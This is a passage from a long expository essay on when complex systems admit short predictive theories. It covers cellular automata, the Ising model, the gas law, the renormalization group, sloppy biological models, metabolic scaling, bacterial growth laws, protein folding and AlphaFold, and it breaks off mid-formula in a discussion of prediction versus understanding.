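Computer scientists can rarely prove that a calculation must take a long time. Wolfram remarks that most of the explicit limits they have proved are weak, and come down to the time it takes to read the question. There is a strong related result for Rule 110, one of the 256 rules. In Rule 110, small structures travel across a regular background and change when they collide. Matthew Cook, who had worked for Wolfram, found a way to arrange them so that the collisions carry out a computation, and published the proof in 2004. Rule 110 is therefore universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer program can. Turing's result then implies that no procedure can answer every question about what Rule 110 will eventually do from every starting row.

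Whether universality proves that Rule 110 is irreducible, as people often claim, depends on what they mean by "irreducible". Wolfram points out that universality doesn't determine how hard it is to predict what follows from a particular starting row, or how long a particular calculation must take. For example, a row of zeros stays a row of zeros forever. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that if many computers working side by side could drastically speed up the prediction of Rule 110 from every starting row, they could do the same for every problem that one computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

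No one has proved even that Rule 30 is universal. Wolfram also suspects that irreducible processes are common in nature, and that this is why scientists find complex systems so hard to model. This conjecture is much bolder, because it concerns systems whose exact rules we often don't know.

### Predicting less

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, two physicists, objected that scientists seldom need every detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for ways to blur the cellular automata so that a simpler rule would predict the blurred picture. They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and replaced each block with a single cell, using some fixed recipe $P$. The blurring works if there is a rule $B$ such that, for every row $x$,

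$$P(A^N(x))=B(P(x)) ,$$

where $A^N$ means running the original rule for $N$ steps. One can then blur the row at the start and run $B$, and the result is the same as running the original and blurring at the end.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. If we replace each block of three cells with a 1 when all three are 1, and with a 0 otherwise, the resulting cells follow Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step. Every stretch of ones therefore loses a cell at each end per step, so we know without running the rule that a stretch of twenty will be gone after ten steps.

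Israeli and Goldenfeld found a blurring for 240 of the 256 rules. However, nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Of the 256, they regarded only Rule 110 and its mirror images as proven to be irreducible, and they acknowledge that the predictable blurring they found for Rule 110 is trivial. The sequence 01010 can occur in the starting row, but Rule 110 never produces it. If one writes 1 for a block of 01010 and 0 for every other block, the blurred row is always zero after the start. This prediction is correct, but it is only that 01010 will not appear in those blocks. They also constructed an automaton that runs Rule 110 and Rule 128 side by side without interaction, and made it predictable by ignoring Rule 110. These examples show that an irreducible system can have predictable features, but not that those features will be interesting.

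Rule 30 was among the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not blur. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they blamed limited computing power and argued that almost every automaton can be blurred if the blocks are large enough. Song and Grochow extended the search from blocks of four to blocks of seven in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), using a method that abandons a recipe at the first contradiction. Checking every recipe by brute force would have taken about $10^{27}$ years. They found 56 new blurrings, more than half of the same empty kind as Rule 110's, but none for the 16 rules. Both searches looked only for blurred rules that are right every time, so they could have missed an approximate rule, which is all physicists usually need.

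Averages, the obvious substitute for details, aren't always predictable either. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008; journal version 2009) proved this for a version of the Ising model in which the coupling strength can vary between pairs of neighbouring atoms within a block, and the same block repeats across an infinite plane. They chose the couplings so that a block has the lowest energy when the atoms along one edge are the correct output of a logical operation on the atoms along the opposite edge. They then joined such blocks so that each row of blocks carries out one step of a cellular automaton. A magnetic field along the edge of the plane sets the starting row, and the lowest-energy arrangement of the whole magnet shows every step the automaton will ever take.

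Finally, Gu and colleagues added large blocks of atoms that all point one way or all point the other, depending on a single cell of the automaton. These blocks dominate the average, so the magnetism of the whole plane shows whether more or less than half of the automaton's cells are 1 over its entire history. With a universal automaton, this can depend on what an arbitrary program eventually does, so no general procedure can calculate the magnetism from the couplings. They note that, by an argument of Chaitin's, there is at least one such magnet for which nobody can prove what the magnetism is. If there were always a proof, a computer could calculate the magnetism by going through all proofs in turn until it found the right one.

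The result holds only for infinite magnets in their lowest-energy state, and a computer could in principle work out any finite one. Gu and colleagues answer that physicists rely on infinite systems to understand real ones, since a sharp phase transition, such as a magnet's sudden loss of magnetism at the critical temperature, strictly exists only in an infinite system. This reply is reasonable, but they are less convincing when they suggest that the ordinary three-dimensional Ising model may have no known solution because none exists. Their proof works by writing a program into the couplings, which can't be done in the ordinary model because all its couplings are the same. In that model's lowest-energy state, all the atoms point the same way.

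## How a complicated system can have a simple large-scale theory

Most matter is less awkward than Gu and colleagues' magnets. The air in a bicycle tyre follows one of the shortest laws in physics,

$$PV=nRT ,$$

where $P$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $T$ the temperature above absolute zero, $n$ the amount of gas in moles and $R$ a constant. A litre of air at room temperature contains about $2.5\times10^{22}$ molecules, and it would take six numbers to give the position and velocity of each. The gas law leaves out all of them.

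### From molecules to the gas law

Consider one molecule of mass $m$ in a cubic box with sides of length $L$, moving towards the right-hand wall at speed $v_x$. When it bounces off, its momentum changes by $2mv_x$, and it comes back to the same wall after a time $2L/v_x$. On average it therefore pushes on the wall with a force of $mv_x^2/L$. Dividing by the wall's area gives a pressure of $mv_x^2/V$. For $N$ molecules the contributions add up to

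$$P=\frac{Nm\,\overline{v_x^2}}{V},$$

where the bar means an average over all the molecules. They move in every direction equally, so the average of $v_x^2$ is a third of the average of the full speed squared. Temperature measures the average energy of this motion, $\tfrac12m\overline{v^2}=\tfrac32k_BT$. Putting these together gives $PV=Nk_BT$, which is the gas law with molecules counted singly instead of in moles.

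The law is useful because the average barely fluctuates. At a fixed temperature, the total energy of motion of 100 molecules typically fluctuates by about 8 per cent. In the litre of air it fluctuates by about five parts in a trillion, which no pressure gauge can detect.

The averages would not settle down like this if the molecules' motion kept depending on how they started. If all of them started out moving left and right and never collided, they would press on two walls of the box and not on the other four. In ordinary air, each molecule collides several billion times a second, and after a few collisions its speed and direction hardly depend on what they were before. Any two litres of air with the same amount of gas at the same temperature therefore have the same pressure, whatever their histories.

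The molecules must also be alike in taking up little room and hardly attracting one another, but their masses can differ. In air, oxygen molecules are about a seventh heavier than nitrogen molecules. They move more slowly on average, by just enough to have the same average energy, so the law doesn't depend on molecular mass. When a gas is close to condensing, its molecules take up too much of the space and attract one another too strongly for the law to hold. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals corrected much of the error by adding two constants for each substance, one for the size of its molecules and one for their attraction.

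### Why magnets and boiling liquids share a theory

This sort of averaging treats the molecules as nearly independent, which doesn't work for a magnet close to its critical temperature. There the atoms form patches that point the same way, in every size up to that of the whole magnet. Water behaves similarly near 374 °C and 218 atmospheres, where liquid and steam become indistinguishable and denser and thinner patches form at every scale.

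Materials as different as water and magnets behave alike near their critical points. As water warms towards its critical temperature $T_c$, the difference in density between liquid and steam shrinks to zero in proportion to $(T_c-T)^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ about 0.33. The magnetism of many magnets vanishes with the same exponent, as it does in the three-dimensional Ising model. The exponent for Onsager's flat grid is $1/8$. The exponent depends on the number of dimensions and a few other general features, such as whether the atoms can point in two directions or in any direction, but not on the chemistry. Physicists call this universality. The critical temperature isn't universal, so they have to measure or calculate it for each material.

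Leo Kadanoff suggested an explanation in 1966, and Kenneth Wilson turned it into a method of calculation, the renormalization group, in the early 1970s. The method is to view the system from further and further away and see how its rule changes. The single row of atoms that Ising solved is the easiest example. Remove every second atom, and ask how strongly the remaining atoms must be coupled to behave exactly as they did before. If $K=J/k_BT$ is the old coupling, measured against the temperature, then adding up the two possible directions of each missing atom gives a new coupling $K'$ with

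$$\tanh K'=\tanh^2K .$$

If $K$ is 1, $\tanh K$ is 0.76. Squaring it repeatedly gives 0.58, 0.34, 0.11 and 0.013. After four rounds each remaining atom stands for sixteen, and the coupling is almost zero. The same happens from any starting strength, because the square of a number between 0 and 1 is smaller than the number. Atoms far apart are therefore independent, and the row can't be magnetic at any temperature above absolute zero, as Ising found.

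On a grid, removing atoms creates new couplings between more distant neighbours, so physicists have to follow a long list of numbers and make approximations. Near the critical point, nearly all these numbers settle to the same values as the procedure is repeated, whatever they were at first. In a simple magnet, only two departures from these values grow, one measuring how far the temperature is from critical and the other measuring the outside magnetic field. Two materials with different rules for their atoms therefore end up with the same rule at large scales, which is why they share their exponents. Israeli and Goldenfeld used a version of this procedure to blur cellular automata, but they required the blurred rule to be right every time.

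The physicist Philip Anderson drew a more general conclusion in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that one can work out the rest of science from them. His main argument concerned symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid that can point in either of two directions. The laws are the same for both, and the molecule flips between them some thirty billion times a second. A heavier molecule of the same shape flips more slowly, and nobody had measured any flipping in one that was heavier still. Large objects can stay in a state that is less symmetrical than the laws they obey. Ising's formula for the energy is likewise the same for up and down, yet a cold magnet points one way. One wouldn't guess this from the rule for a pair of atoms, and describing it requires the magnetism of the whole, a quantity that a single pair doesn't have.

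Large-scale laws can sometimes be derived from small-scale ones. Onsager and Yang derived the magnetism of the flat grid from the rule for pairs, although they already knew that magnets exist and what they wanted to calculate. People therefore go too far when they cite Anderson as if the laws at the two scales were unrelated. His argument also does not imply that the laws at a larger scale will be short.

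### Models with more constants than they need

A biologist can't simplify a cell by removing every second molecule, but can test how much the details matter by changing the constants in a model and seeing whether its predictions change. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls the first approach a compression of the system's states and the second a compression of its parameters. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), the physicists Machta, Chachra and colleagues showed how the two are connected.

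In one model, particles hop along a row of sites. At each step a particle stays where it is or moves up to three sites either way, so the rule has seven constants, which are the probabilities of the seven possible moves. Suppose one rule gives each move a probability of $1/7$, while another rules out moves of exactly two sites and gives each of the other five a probability of $1/5$. The rules can be told apart after one step, because two sevenths of the particles under the first rule are then two sites from where they started, while none of those under the second rule are. But under both rules the average displacement per step is zero and the average squared displacement is 4. So after 100 steps, both groups of particles form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 sites, and the heights of the two curves at the centre differ by less than a tenth of a per cent.

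Physicists describe this large-scale behaviour with the diffusion equation,

$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}=D\frac{\partial^2\rho}{\partial x^2}-v\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial x}+R\rho ,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of particles, $D$ the rate at which they spread, $v$ their drift and $R$ the rate at which new ones appear. To find out why these three constants are enough, Machta and colleagues calculated the Fisher information matrix, a table of how strongly small changes in the seven original constants affect what an observer would see. From it one can find independent combinations of the constants and rank them by how easy a change in each would be to detect. The combinations that matter most are called stiff, and those that hardly matter are called sloppy.

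After one step, all seven combinations were equally easy to detect. After several steps, their sensitivities differed by many orders of magnitude. The top three set $R$, $v$ and $D$, in that order, and the rest set finer and finer details of the curve's shape. If particles neither appear nor vanish, and nothing makes them drift, only $D$ matters in the long run.

Machta and colleagues then did the same for an Ising model with 13 constants, a magnetic field and twelve couplings between near and slightly more distant neighbours. They simulated a grid of 64 by 64 atoms at the critical temperature, but calculated the sensitivities from half of the atoms, then a quarter, and so on. Changes in the temperature and the field stayed almost as easy to detect, while changes in the other combinations of constants became harder to detect by a steady factor each time. The renormalization group picks out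 the same two quantities, temperature and field.

Six years earlier, in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues had looked for this pattern in 17 published models of biological processes such as the cell cycle, daily rhythms and metabolism. Each model had between about ten and more than 200 constants. They calculated how much small changes to the constants' published values would alter the level of every molecule over time. In all but one model, the sensitivity to the most important combination of constants was more than a million times the sensitivity to the least important. Sensitivity is measured on a squared scale, so the least important combination would have to change by more than a thousand times as much to have the same effect.

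One of the 17 models describes the fruit fly's segment genes, the network von Dassow and his colleagues modelled. Sloppiness may help explain why as many as one in 200 of their randomly chosen sets of constants worked.

Most of the constants can still matter. If a model's output depends on the product of two constants, doubling one and halving the other has no effect, but doubling only one doubles the product. Gutenkunst and colleagues showed this with a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. Other researchers had fitted its 48 constants to 68 measurements, which left every constant uncertain by a factor of more than 50. The fitted model still gave a precise prediction of how one protein would respond when a drug blocked part of the network. To make an equally precise prediction by measuring the constants directly, experimenters would need to know all 24 relevant ones to within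 25 per cent. Leaving any one of about 18 of these poorly known would make the prediction very uncertain, even if they measured all the others precisely.

A sloppy model can therefore make good predictions before anyone knows its constants, but that doesn't make the model short, and a biologist may still need all its equations. Gutenkunst and colleagues found no clear dividing line between important and unimportant combinations of constants, and the important ones tended to mix many of the constants. Physicists can discard the hopping rule and keep the diffusion equation, but Machta and colleagues point out that this isn't possible in many other fields, because there is no wide gap between the scale of the parts and the scale at which people observe them.

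### Metabolic rate and body mass

Two regularities in biology look more like the gas law, because each relates a few summary quantities by a short formula. One concerns the rate $B$ at which a resting, fasting animal uses energy. Across species it grows with body mass $M$ roughly as

$$B=B_0M^{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha$ less than 1.

*On the thermodynamic origin of metabolic scaling* traces an explanation to 1839, when Sarrus and Rameaux proposed that an animal's metabolic rate depends on how fast it loses heat. If two animals have the same shape and one is twice as long, it has four times the surface area and eight times the mass, so surface area grows as $M^{2/3}$. Max Rubner checked this in dogs in 1883. In the twentieth century, Max Kleiber collected data from a wider range of species and found an exponent close to $3/4$. An elephant has about 10,000 times the mass of a rat, so it should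 use about 1,000 times as much energy if the exponent is $3/4$ and about 464 times as much if it is $2/3$.

In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the exponent $3/4$ from the way blood vessels branch. One large vessel leaves the heart and splits into $n$ smaller ones, each of which splits in the same way, until after $N$ rounds there are $N_{cap}=n^N$ capillaries. They assumed that capillaries are the same size in all mammals and deliver oxygen at the same rate, so metabolic rate is proportional to the number of capillaries. They also assumed that the vessels at every level together supply the whole body, which makes each vessel shorter than its parent by a factor of $n^{1/3}$. Finally, they assumed that natural selection has minimised the work of pumping blood, which implies that in the larger vessels the total cross-section stays the same at each split.

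If every split is in two, the vessels at each level are then 1.26 times as long as those at the next level down and have the same total cross-section, so they hold 1.26 times as much blood. Most of the blood is therefore in the large vessels, and an animal with more levels needs more blood for each capillary. Adding up the levels gives approximately

$$V_{blood}\propto N_{cap}\times n^{N/3}=N_{cap}^{4/3}.$$

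Blood volume is proportional to body mass, so the number of capillaries, and with it the metabolic rate, grows as $M^{3/4}$.

This has some of the appeal of the gas law's derivation. The model treats all vessels at the same level as identical, and the branching number $n$ cancels out. But Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008), in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, calculated the sum exactly and found that it gives $3/4$ only for an infinitely large animal. In small vessels friction matters most, and minimising it makes the total cross-section grow at each split. In the original model with two-way splits, this applies to about the last 24 levels, a large part of any real animal's network. For mammals from shrews to whales, the model then predicts an exponent of 0.81, which would give the elephant about 1,700 times the rat's metabolic rate. It also predicts a slight curve in a graph of the logarithms.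 Savage and colleagues found a curve in the data, but it bends the other way. They still think supply networks are the right place to look for an explanation, and that the model needs more biological detail.

The exponent is also in dispute. *Mass, phylogeny, and temperature are sufficient to explain differences in metabolic scaling* lists researchers who support $2/3$, others who support $3/4$, and others who think it differs between groups of animals. Measurements have not settled the dispute because species of the same mass can easily differ in metabolic rate by a factor of two, which makes the result depend on which species one includes. Craig White and Roger Seymour, who favour $2/3$, left out cud-chewing animals, which are hard to measure with an empty gut.

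Agutter and Wheatley (2004), in *Metabolic scaling*, reviewed the proposed explanations and had serious reservations about all of them. They suggested that no one model may fit every case. In 2012, *Supply-Side Constraints Are Insufficient to Explain the Ontogenetic Scaling of Metabolic Rate* treated as certain only that exponents between 0 and 1 are far more common than others and that nobody fully understands the mechanism. Similarly, Robert Boyle published his law of gases in 1662, long before physicists agreed on a molecular explanation for it. But Boyle's law was accurate enough for later theorists to test their explanations against it, and a law whose exponent might be $2/3$ or $3/4$ is much less useful for this.

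### How fast bacteria grow

The other regularity concerns ribosomes, the molecular machines that build a cell's proteins. Since the 1950s biologists have known that *E. coli* contains more of them when it grows faster. If $\phi_R$ is the share of the cell's protein that belongs to ribosomes, and $\lambda$ is the growth rate, then changing the food gives a straight line:

$$\phi_R=\phi_0+\frac{\lambda}{\gamma}.$$

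Scott, Klumpp and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of robust growth laws from optimal regulation of ribosome synthesis*, give the standard explanation. When bacteria grow steadily, their total protein doubles as often as their number does. If every working ribosome builds protein at the same speed, doubling the growth rate takes twice as many working ribosomes. The constant $\gamma$ reflects that speed, and $\phi_0$ is the share of ribosomes that aren't working.

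The line slopes the other way if one keeps the food the same and slows the ribosomes down with a low dose of an antibiotic. The bacteria then grow more slowly but make more ribosomes:

$$\phi_R=\phi_{max}-\frac{\lambda}{\nu}.$$

Here $\phi_{max}$ is the share of protein that the cell can divide between ribosomes and the proteins that process food, so more of one must mean less of the other. The quantity $\nu$ measures how good the food is.

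In 2010 Matthew Scott, Terence Hwa and their colleagues combined the two lines into a formula for the growth rate,

$$\lambda=\frac{\phi_{max}-\phi_0}{1/\gamma+1/\nu}.$$

It has the same form as Ohm's law for two resistances in series, with growth in place of current. Physics Today's *Cell growth, gene expression, and their interdependence* (2011) reports that Hwa made this comparison because engineers can use Ohm's law to design circuits without knowing how electrons move through metals.

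With the values that Scott and colleagues use, $\gamma=5.9$ per hour, $\phi_0=0.07$ and $\phi_{max}=0.55$, bacteria on a poor food with $\nu=2.5$ double every 49 minutes and have 21 per cent of their protein in ribosomes. On a rich food with $\nu=5.8$, they double every 30 minutes and have 31 per cent in ribosomes. Hwa and his colleagues tested the formula on mutants whose ribosomes work slowly and on others that make large amounts of a useless protein. The useless protein takes up part of the 48 per cent of protein that the cell can reallocate, so growth should fall by a quarter if it makes up 12 per cent of all protein. According to Physics Today, the model passed both tests.

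A cell of *E. coli* has thousands of kinds of protein, which do different jobs, so the simplicity can't come from averaging over similar parts. Scott and Hwa (2023), in *Shaping bacterial gene expression by physiological and proteome allocation constraints*, attribute it to limits that hold whatever the details of the chemistry. The concentration of protein in the cell stays nearly constant, so the shares of the different proteins must add up to 100 per cent, and in steady growth everything must double at the same rate. Other growing cells face similar limits. *Principles of cellular resource allocation revealed by condition-dependent proteome profiling* reports that in budding yeast, too, the share of ribosomal protein rises in a straight line with growth rate, from about 8 per cent in the slowest-growing cells to about 30 per cent in fast-growing ones.

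The formula has limits. *The protein translation machinery is expressed for maximal efficiency in Escherichia coli* found a nearly straight line above a growth rate of about 0.3 per hour (a doubling time of a little over two hours). Slower cells have more ribosomes than the line predicts. Meghrazi and Otto (2026), in *Bridging energy and proteome allocation models allows prediction of the resource cost*, point out that ribosomes don't work at a constant speed, but slow to about half their maximum as growth approaches zero. This alone should bend the line, but the line doesn't bend as expected, so the standard explanation must be incomplete. Researchers are still working out how inactive ribosomes and the breakdown of proteins affect the line.

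The quality of a food is also less clear than the formula makes it look, and *Plasticity of growth laws tunes resource allocation strategies in bacteria* remarks that the precise meaning of $\nu$ is still uncertain. Experimenters infer $\nu$ from how the bacteria grow, so a biologist can't use the formula to predict how fast *E. coli* will grow on a sugar that nobody has tried. *Environment-specificity and universality of the microbial growth law* argues that the relation between ribosomes and growth depends on the environment more than the word "law" suggests. Still, within its range this is a short theory of a living cell's summary quantities, and experiments have confirmed predictions made from it.

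### Brains and gases

Many neuroscientists hope for a similar theory of the brain, one that describes its activity with a manageable number of quantities and leaves out the individual cells. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, trace part of this hope to the theory of gases and argue that the comparison fails. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and may have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth.

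Brain cells are less alike than gas molecules, so the existence of a simple theory of gases is no reason to expect one of the brain. But this rules out only one way of arriving at a simple theory. The proteins in a bacterium are as unlike one another as brain cells are, yet a formula about ribosomes works because all the proteins share a fixed total. Fisher's theory of height didn't need similar parts either.

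Long memory doesn't always rule out a simple theory either. A fridge magnet can stay magnetised in the same direction for years, and a single number describes that memory. A brain is harder to describe simply because it remembers so much, and so much of that affects what the animal does. A theory of how much energy the brain uses might ignore nearly all of what it remembers, but a theory of how someone recognises their friends would need to include much more. Lillicrap and Kording accept that a simplified model of eye movements, for example, could make useful predictions. Their main argument is about more complicated abilities, which depend on many details learned from the world, and it doesn't rely on the comparison with a gas.

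Whether the reasoning that works for gases applies elsewhere also depends on what one takes the parts to be. It works quite well for the channels in a squid's nerve, which is why Levy could defend the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for leaving out the molecules. It stops working when the parts are the cells in a brain.

None of this is evidence that the brain has a simple large-scale theory. Where a short theory succeeded, there was a reason most of the details didn't affect the result, and people who hope for a theory of the brain still have to find such a reason. Lillicrap and Kording themselves mention some possibilities: brains might consist of largely separate modules, respond almost in proportion to their inputs, or be so noisy that the finer details can't matter much.

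## Protein folding, and whether a large predictive model explains

In *Artificial Intelligence* (Marr, 1977), the British neuroscientist David Marr considered what a theory can look like when most of a system's details matter. He divided theories of how brains and computers process information into two types.

A Type 1 theory is an account of what a system computes and why, with the method worked out later. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into waves of different frequencies, has a theory of this kind. Mathematicians had to work out the theory only once, although a computer and an arrangement of lenses carry out the transform in quite different ways. A Type 1 theory has to do more than name a goal. Marr wrote that "Take the opponent's king" states the aim of chess but hardly describes the problem a player has to solve.

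In a Type 2 case, many processes act at once, and their "interaction is its own simplest description". Marr's first candidate was protein folding. A protein's chain of amino acids curls up into a particular shape, and its job in the cell depends on that shape. At any moment only a few of the forces between its parts are decisive, but different forces become decisive as the chain moves. A simplified theory has to leave some forces out, so it will fail if most of the forces are crucial at some stage. Marr thought there was a spectrum of cases between the two types.

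Marr had met the problem in his own work on vision. Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only if they differ in the brightness of single points or of pairs of points. This rule was short and fitted much of the data, but Julesz himself found textures that differ in the brightness of pairs of points and still look the same. Marr replaced it with a collection of processes that group nearby marks, some with a seemingly arbitrary bias toward vertical or horizontal lines. He suspected that English grammar might be similar, a set of useful conventions with no deep theory behind them.

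Finding a Type 1 theory for a problem shows that one exists, but failing to find one does not show that there is none, much as Chaitin's theorem would lead one to expect. Marr also warned that the details of a large program that solves a problem may obscure a simple theory. He thought such a program was interesting only if it worked, since that might be its only merit.

John von Neumann, one of the designers of the first computers, had suggested something similar in 1948, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a network of idealised nerve cells can do anything that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. Von Neumann wondered whether such a description is always available. A triangle is easy to define, but people also recognise triangles with curved sides or missing corners, and they notice countless other resemblances.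 A full verbal description of these abilities might be longer than a wiring diagram of the visual part of the brain. In that case the brain would be the simplest description of itself. He offered this as a possibility, and nobody has proved it.

### What physics says about folding

The physical theory of folding begins with a short principle. In the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues at the National Institutes of Health unfolded ribonuclease, a protein of 124 amino acids, and broke the four chemical bonds that join eight of those amino acids in pairs. Eight amino acids can pair up in $7\times5\times3=105$ ways, so joining them at random would restore the right pairs about once in a hundred times. When they removed the unfolding chemicals, nearly all of the protein worked again. Anfinsen concluded that the sequence determines the shape, and that the chain settles into the arrangement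 with the lowest free energy, a quantity that weighs energy against disorder.

That describes in one line what a protein does, but like "take the opponent's king", it gives the goal and not how to reach it. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a protein can't find the best arrangement by trying them all. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, there would be $3^{100}$ arrangements, or about $5\times10^{47}$. At ten trillion per second, trying them all would take about $10^{27}$ years, but many proteins fold in less than a second.

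The usual answer is that the search isn't random. In 1992 Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated that a modest energy penalty for each wrong local arrangement is enough to shorten the search to a biologically reasonable time. Physicists now picture the possible arrangements as a funnel, with many routes leading downhill to the folded shape. This explains how proteins can fold quickly but doesn't give the shape of any particular protein, so Hayek would have called it an explanation of the principle.

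Calculating a particular protein's shape is hard because the folded protein is only slightly more stable than the unfolded one. The difference is about the energy of a few hydrogen bonds, left after thousands of attractions and repulsions nearly cancel. Small errors in the individual forces can therefore add up to the wrong answer, which is close to what Marr feared.

Simulation works for small proteins. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate 12 proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. They used the same formulas for the forces in all 12, and the proteins repeatedly folded into shapes close to those measured in experiments. But the computer had to move the atoms forward by a few millionths of a billionth of a second at a time, so simulating even a thousandth of a second takes hundreds of billions of steps. Most proteins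 are larger, and many fold more slowly. As with three bodies under gravity, applying a fairly short law requires a very long calculation.

### AlphaFold

Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have tested structure prediction every two years. They give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured but not yet published. At the fourteenth contest, in 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google's DeepMind laboratory, placed the backbone of a typical protein to within about 0.96 ångströms. The next best group's typical error was 2.8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across.

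AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. It first looks up the sequences of related proteins in other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous, so positions that change together over evolution are probably close together in space. Physicists had already predicted contacts this way around 2010, using a relative of the Ising model in which each site has 21 states instead of two, one for each amino acid and one for a gap. AlphaFold 2 builds a table of the related sequences and another of all pairs of positions, and passes information back and forth between them through 48 blocks of layers. The last part of the network turns the result into coordinates, and the program repeats the calculation several times to improve them. The network has roughly 93 million parameters,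 trained on about 170,000 measured structures and on its own predictions for other sequences.

Whether the network is a short description depends on the comparison. DeepMind has published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over two for every parameter, so the network is very short compared with the structures it predicts. But its 93 million parameters are far too many for a person to hold in mind. The program also relies on sequence databases that fill more than two terabytes. Its accuracy drops substantially when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences, so part of the description is in the evolutionary record rather than in the network.

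AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. At that year's contest, the assessors called structure prediction nearly solved for single protein domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins, but shapes that change when proteins bind were still difficult. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reported in autumn 2026 that Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, has its own updated version of AlphaFold 3 and 17 candidate drugs under development. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli says 3.5 million scientists use AlphaFold, according to Mint's *The future of science*.

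### From sequence to shape

AlphaFold's success counts against part of Marr's example. Marr thought the promising route was to simulate all the forces and wait for the chain to settle. For most natural proteins, AlphaFold predicts the final shape in minutes without simulating the folding. So the outcome isn't computationally irreducible in practice, at least for proteins with many known relatives. But AlphaFold is a large collection of numbers, and it doesn't supply the short theory that Marr doubted would exist.

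It also leaves out how a protein reaches its final shape. A structure program produces intermediate structures as it improves its answer, and these might have resembled the stages of real folding. Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane tested this in 2022 for AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs. The intermediate structures contained some information about how proteins fold, but they were worse at predicting this than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length, and they had no relation to measured folding speeds.

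For folding speeds there is a short regularity that predates AlphaFold. In 1998 Kevin Plaxco, Kim Simons and David Baker defined the relative contact order of a protein as

$$CO=\frac{1}{L\,N}\sum_{\text{contacts}}\Delta S ,$$

where $L$ is the number of amino acids, $N$ is the number of contacts between them in the folded shape, and $\Delta S$ is how far apart the two amino acids in a contact are along the chain. Among small proteins that fold in a single step, those with a low contact order tend to fold much faster. This makes physical sense, because parts that start close together find each other sooner. One needs the folded structure to calculate $CO$, and AlphaFold can now supply it. A large model and a short formula can therefore work together, with one giving the shape and the other a rough idea of the speed.

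Researchers disagree about how much physics AlphaFold has learned. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold 2 candidate structures without the related sequences, and found that its confidence scores were a good guide to which candidates were accurate. They argued that the network has learned an approximation to the energy, and needs the related sequences mainly to find the right region to search. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and similar programs by altering the pocket where a small molecule attaches to a protein, removing the forces that should hold the molecule there. The programs often put the molecule in the same place anyway, though someone who understood the forces would have expected it to leave. The second result concerns a later model and a different task, so both results can be right.

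### Prediction and understanding

*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, says that AlphaFold "replaces the step where understanding would have happened". Statisticians were arguing about models of this kind long before AlphaFold.

In 2001 Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, described two cultures in statistics. Most statisticians assumed a simple formula for the process that produced the data, then fitted its constants. A small minority treated that process as unknown and judged a model only by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman sided with the minority, partly because he thought simple formulas explained less than they seemed to. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30 for a formula, and several of the resulting formulas may fit the data almost equally well while differing greatly in which variables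 appear to matter.

David Cox, a leading British statistician, replied that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how cancer rates would change if doctors used fewer X-rays. Such predictions are unreliable without some understanding of the underlying process. This seems to me the best practical argument for understanding, and it doesn't depend on the beauty of a formula.

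The linguist Noam Chomsky made a less practical objection at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2011. He complained that researchers who used statistical models of language counted approximating unanalysed data as success. He suggested that one might predict the movements of a swarm of bees from enough film of bees, but that biologists who study bees aren't trying to do that. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, answered in an essay that borrowed Breiman's two cultures. One of his examples was the spelling rule "I before E except after C". He found that "cie" is nearly three times as common as "cei" in a very large collection of text, so a table of frequencies predicts spelling better than the rule.

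Norvig's example suits English spelling, which is largely a record of where words came from. Marr suspected the same of grammar. That is a reason to expect no short theory of spelling, but it doesn't make the table an explanation. The history of "ceiling" and "science" can explain why their spellings differ, which a table of frequencies can't do.

*Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) describes the philosopher Henk de Regt's test for when a theory gives understanding. De Regt calls a theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. An oracle that always gave the right answer would fail, because nobody could see how it got there. Whether a theory passes also depends on the scientists, who may need years of training before they can use it this way.

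Chirimuuta applies the test to devices that read a person's intended movements from the motor cortex, the brain area that controls movement. A method from 1986 assumes that each cell has a favourite direction $\theta_i$ and fires at a rate

$$r_i=b_i+k_i\cos(\theta-\theta_i)$$

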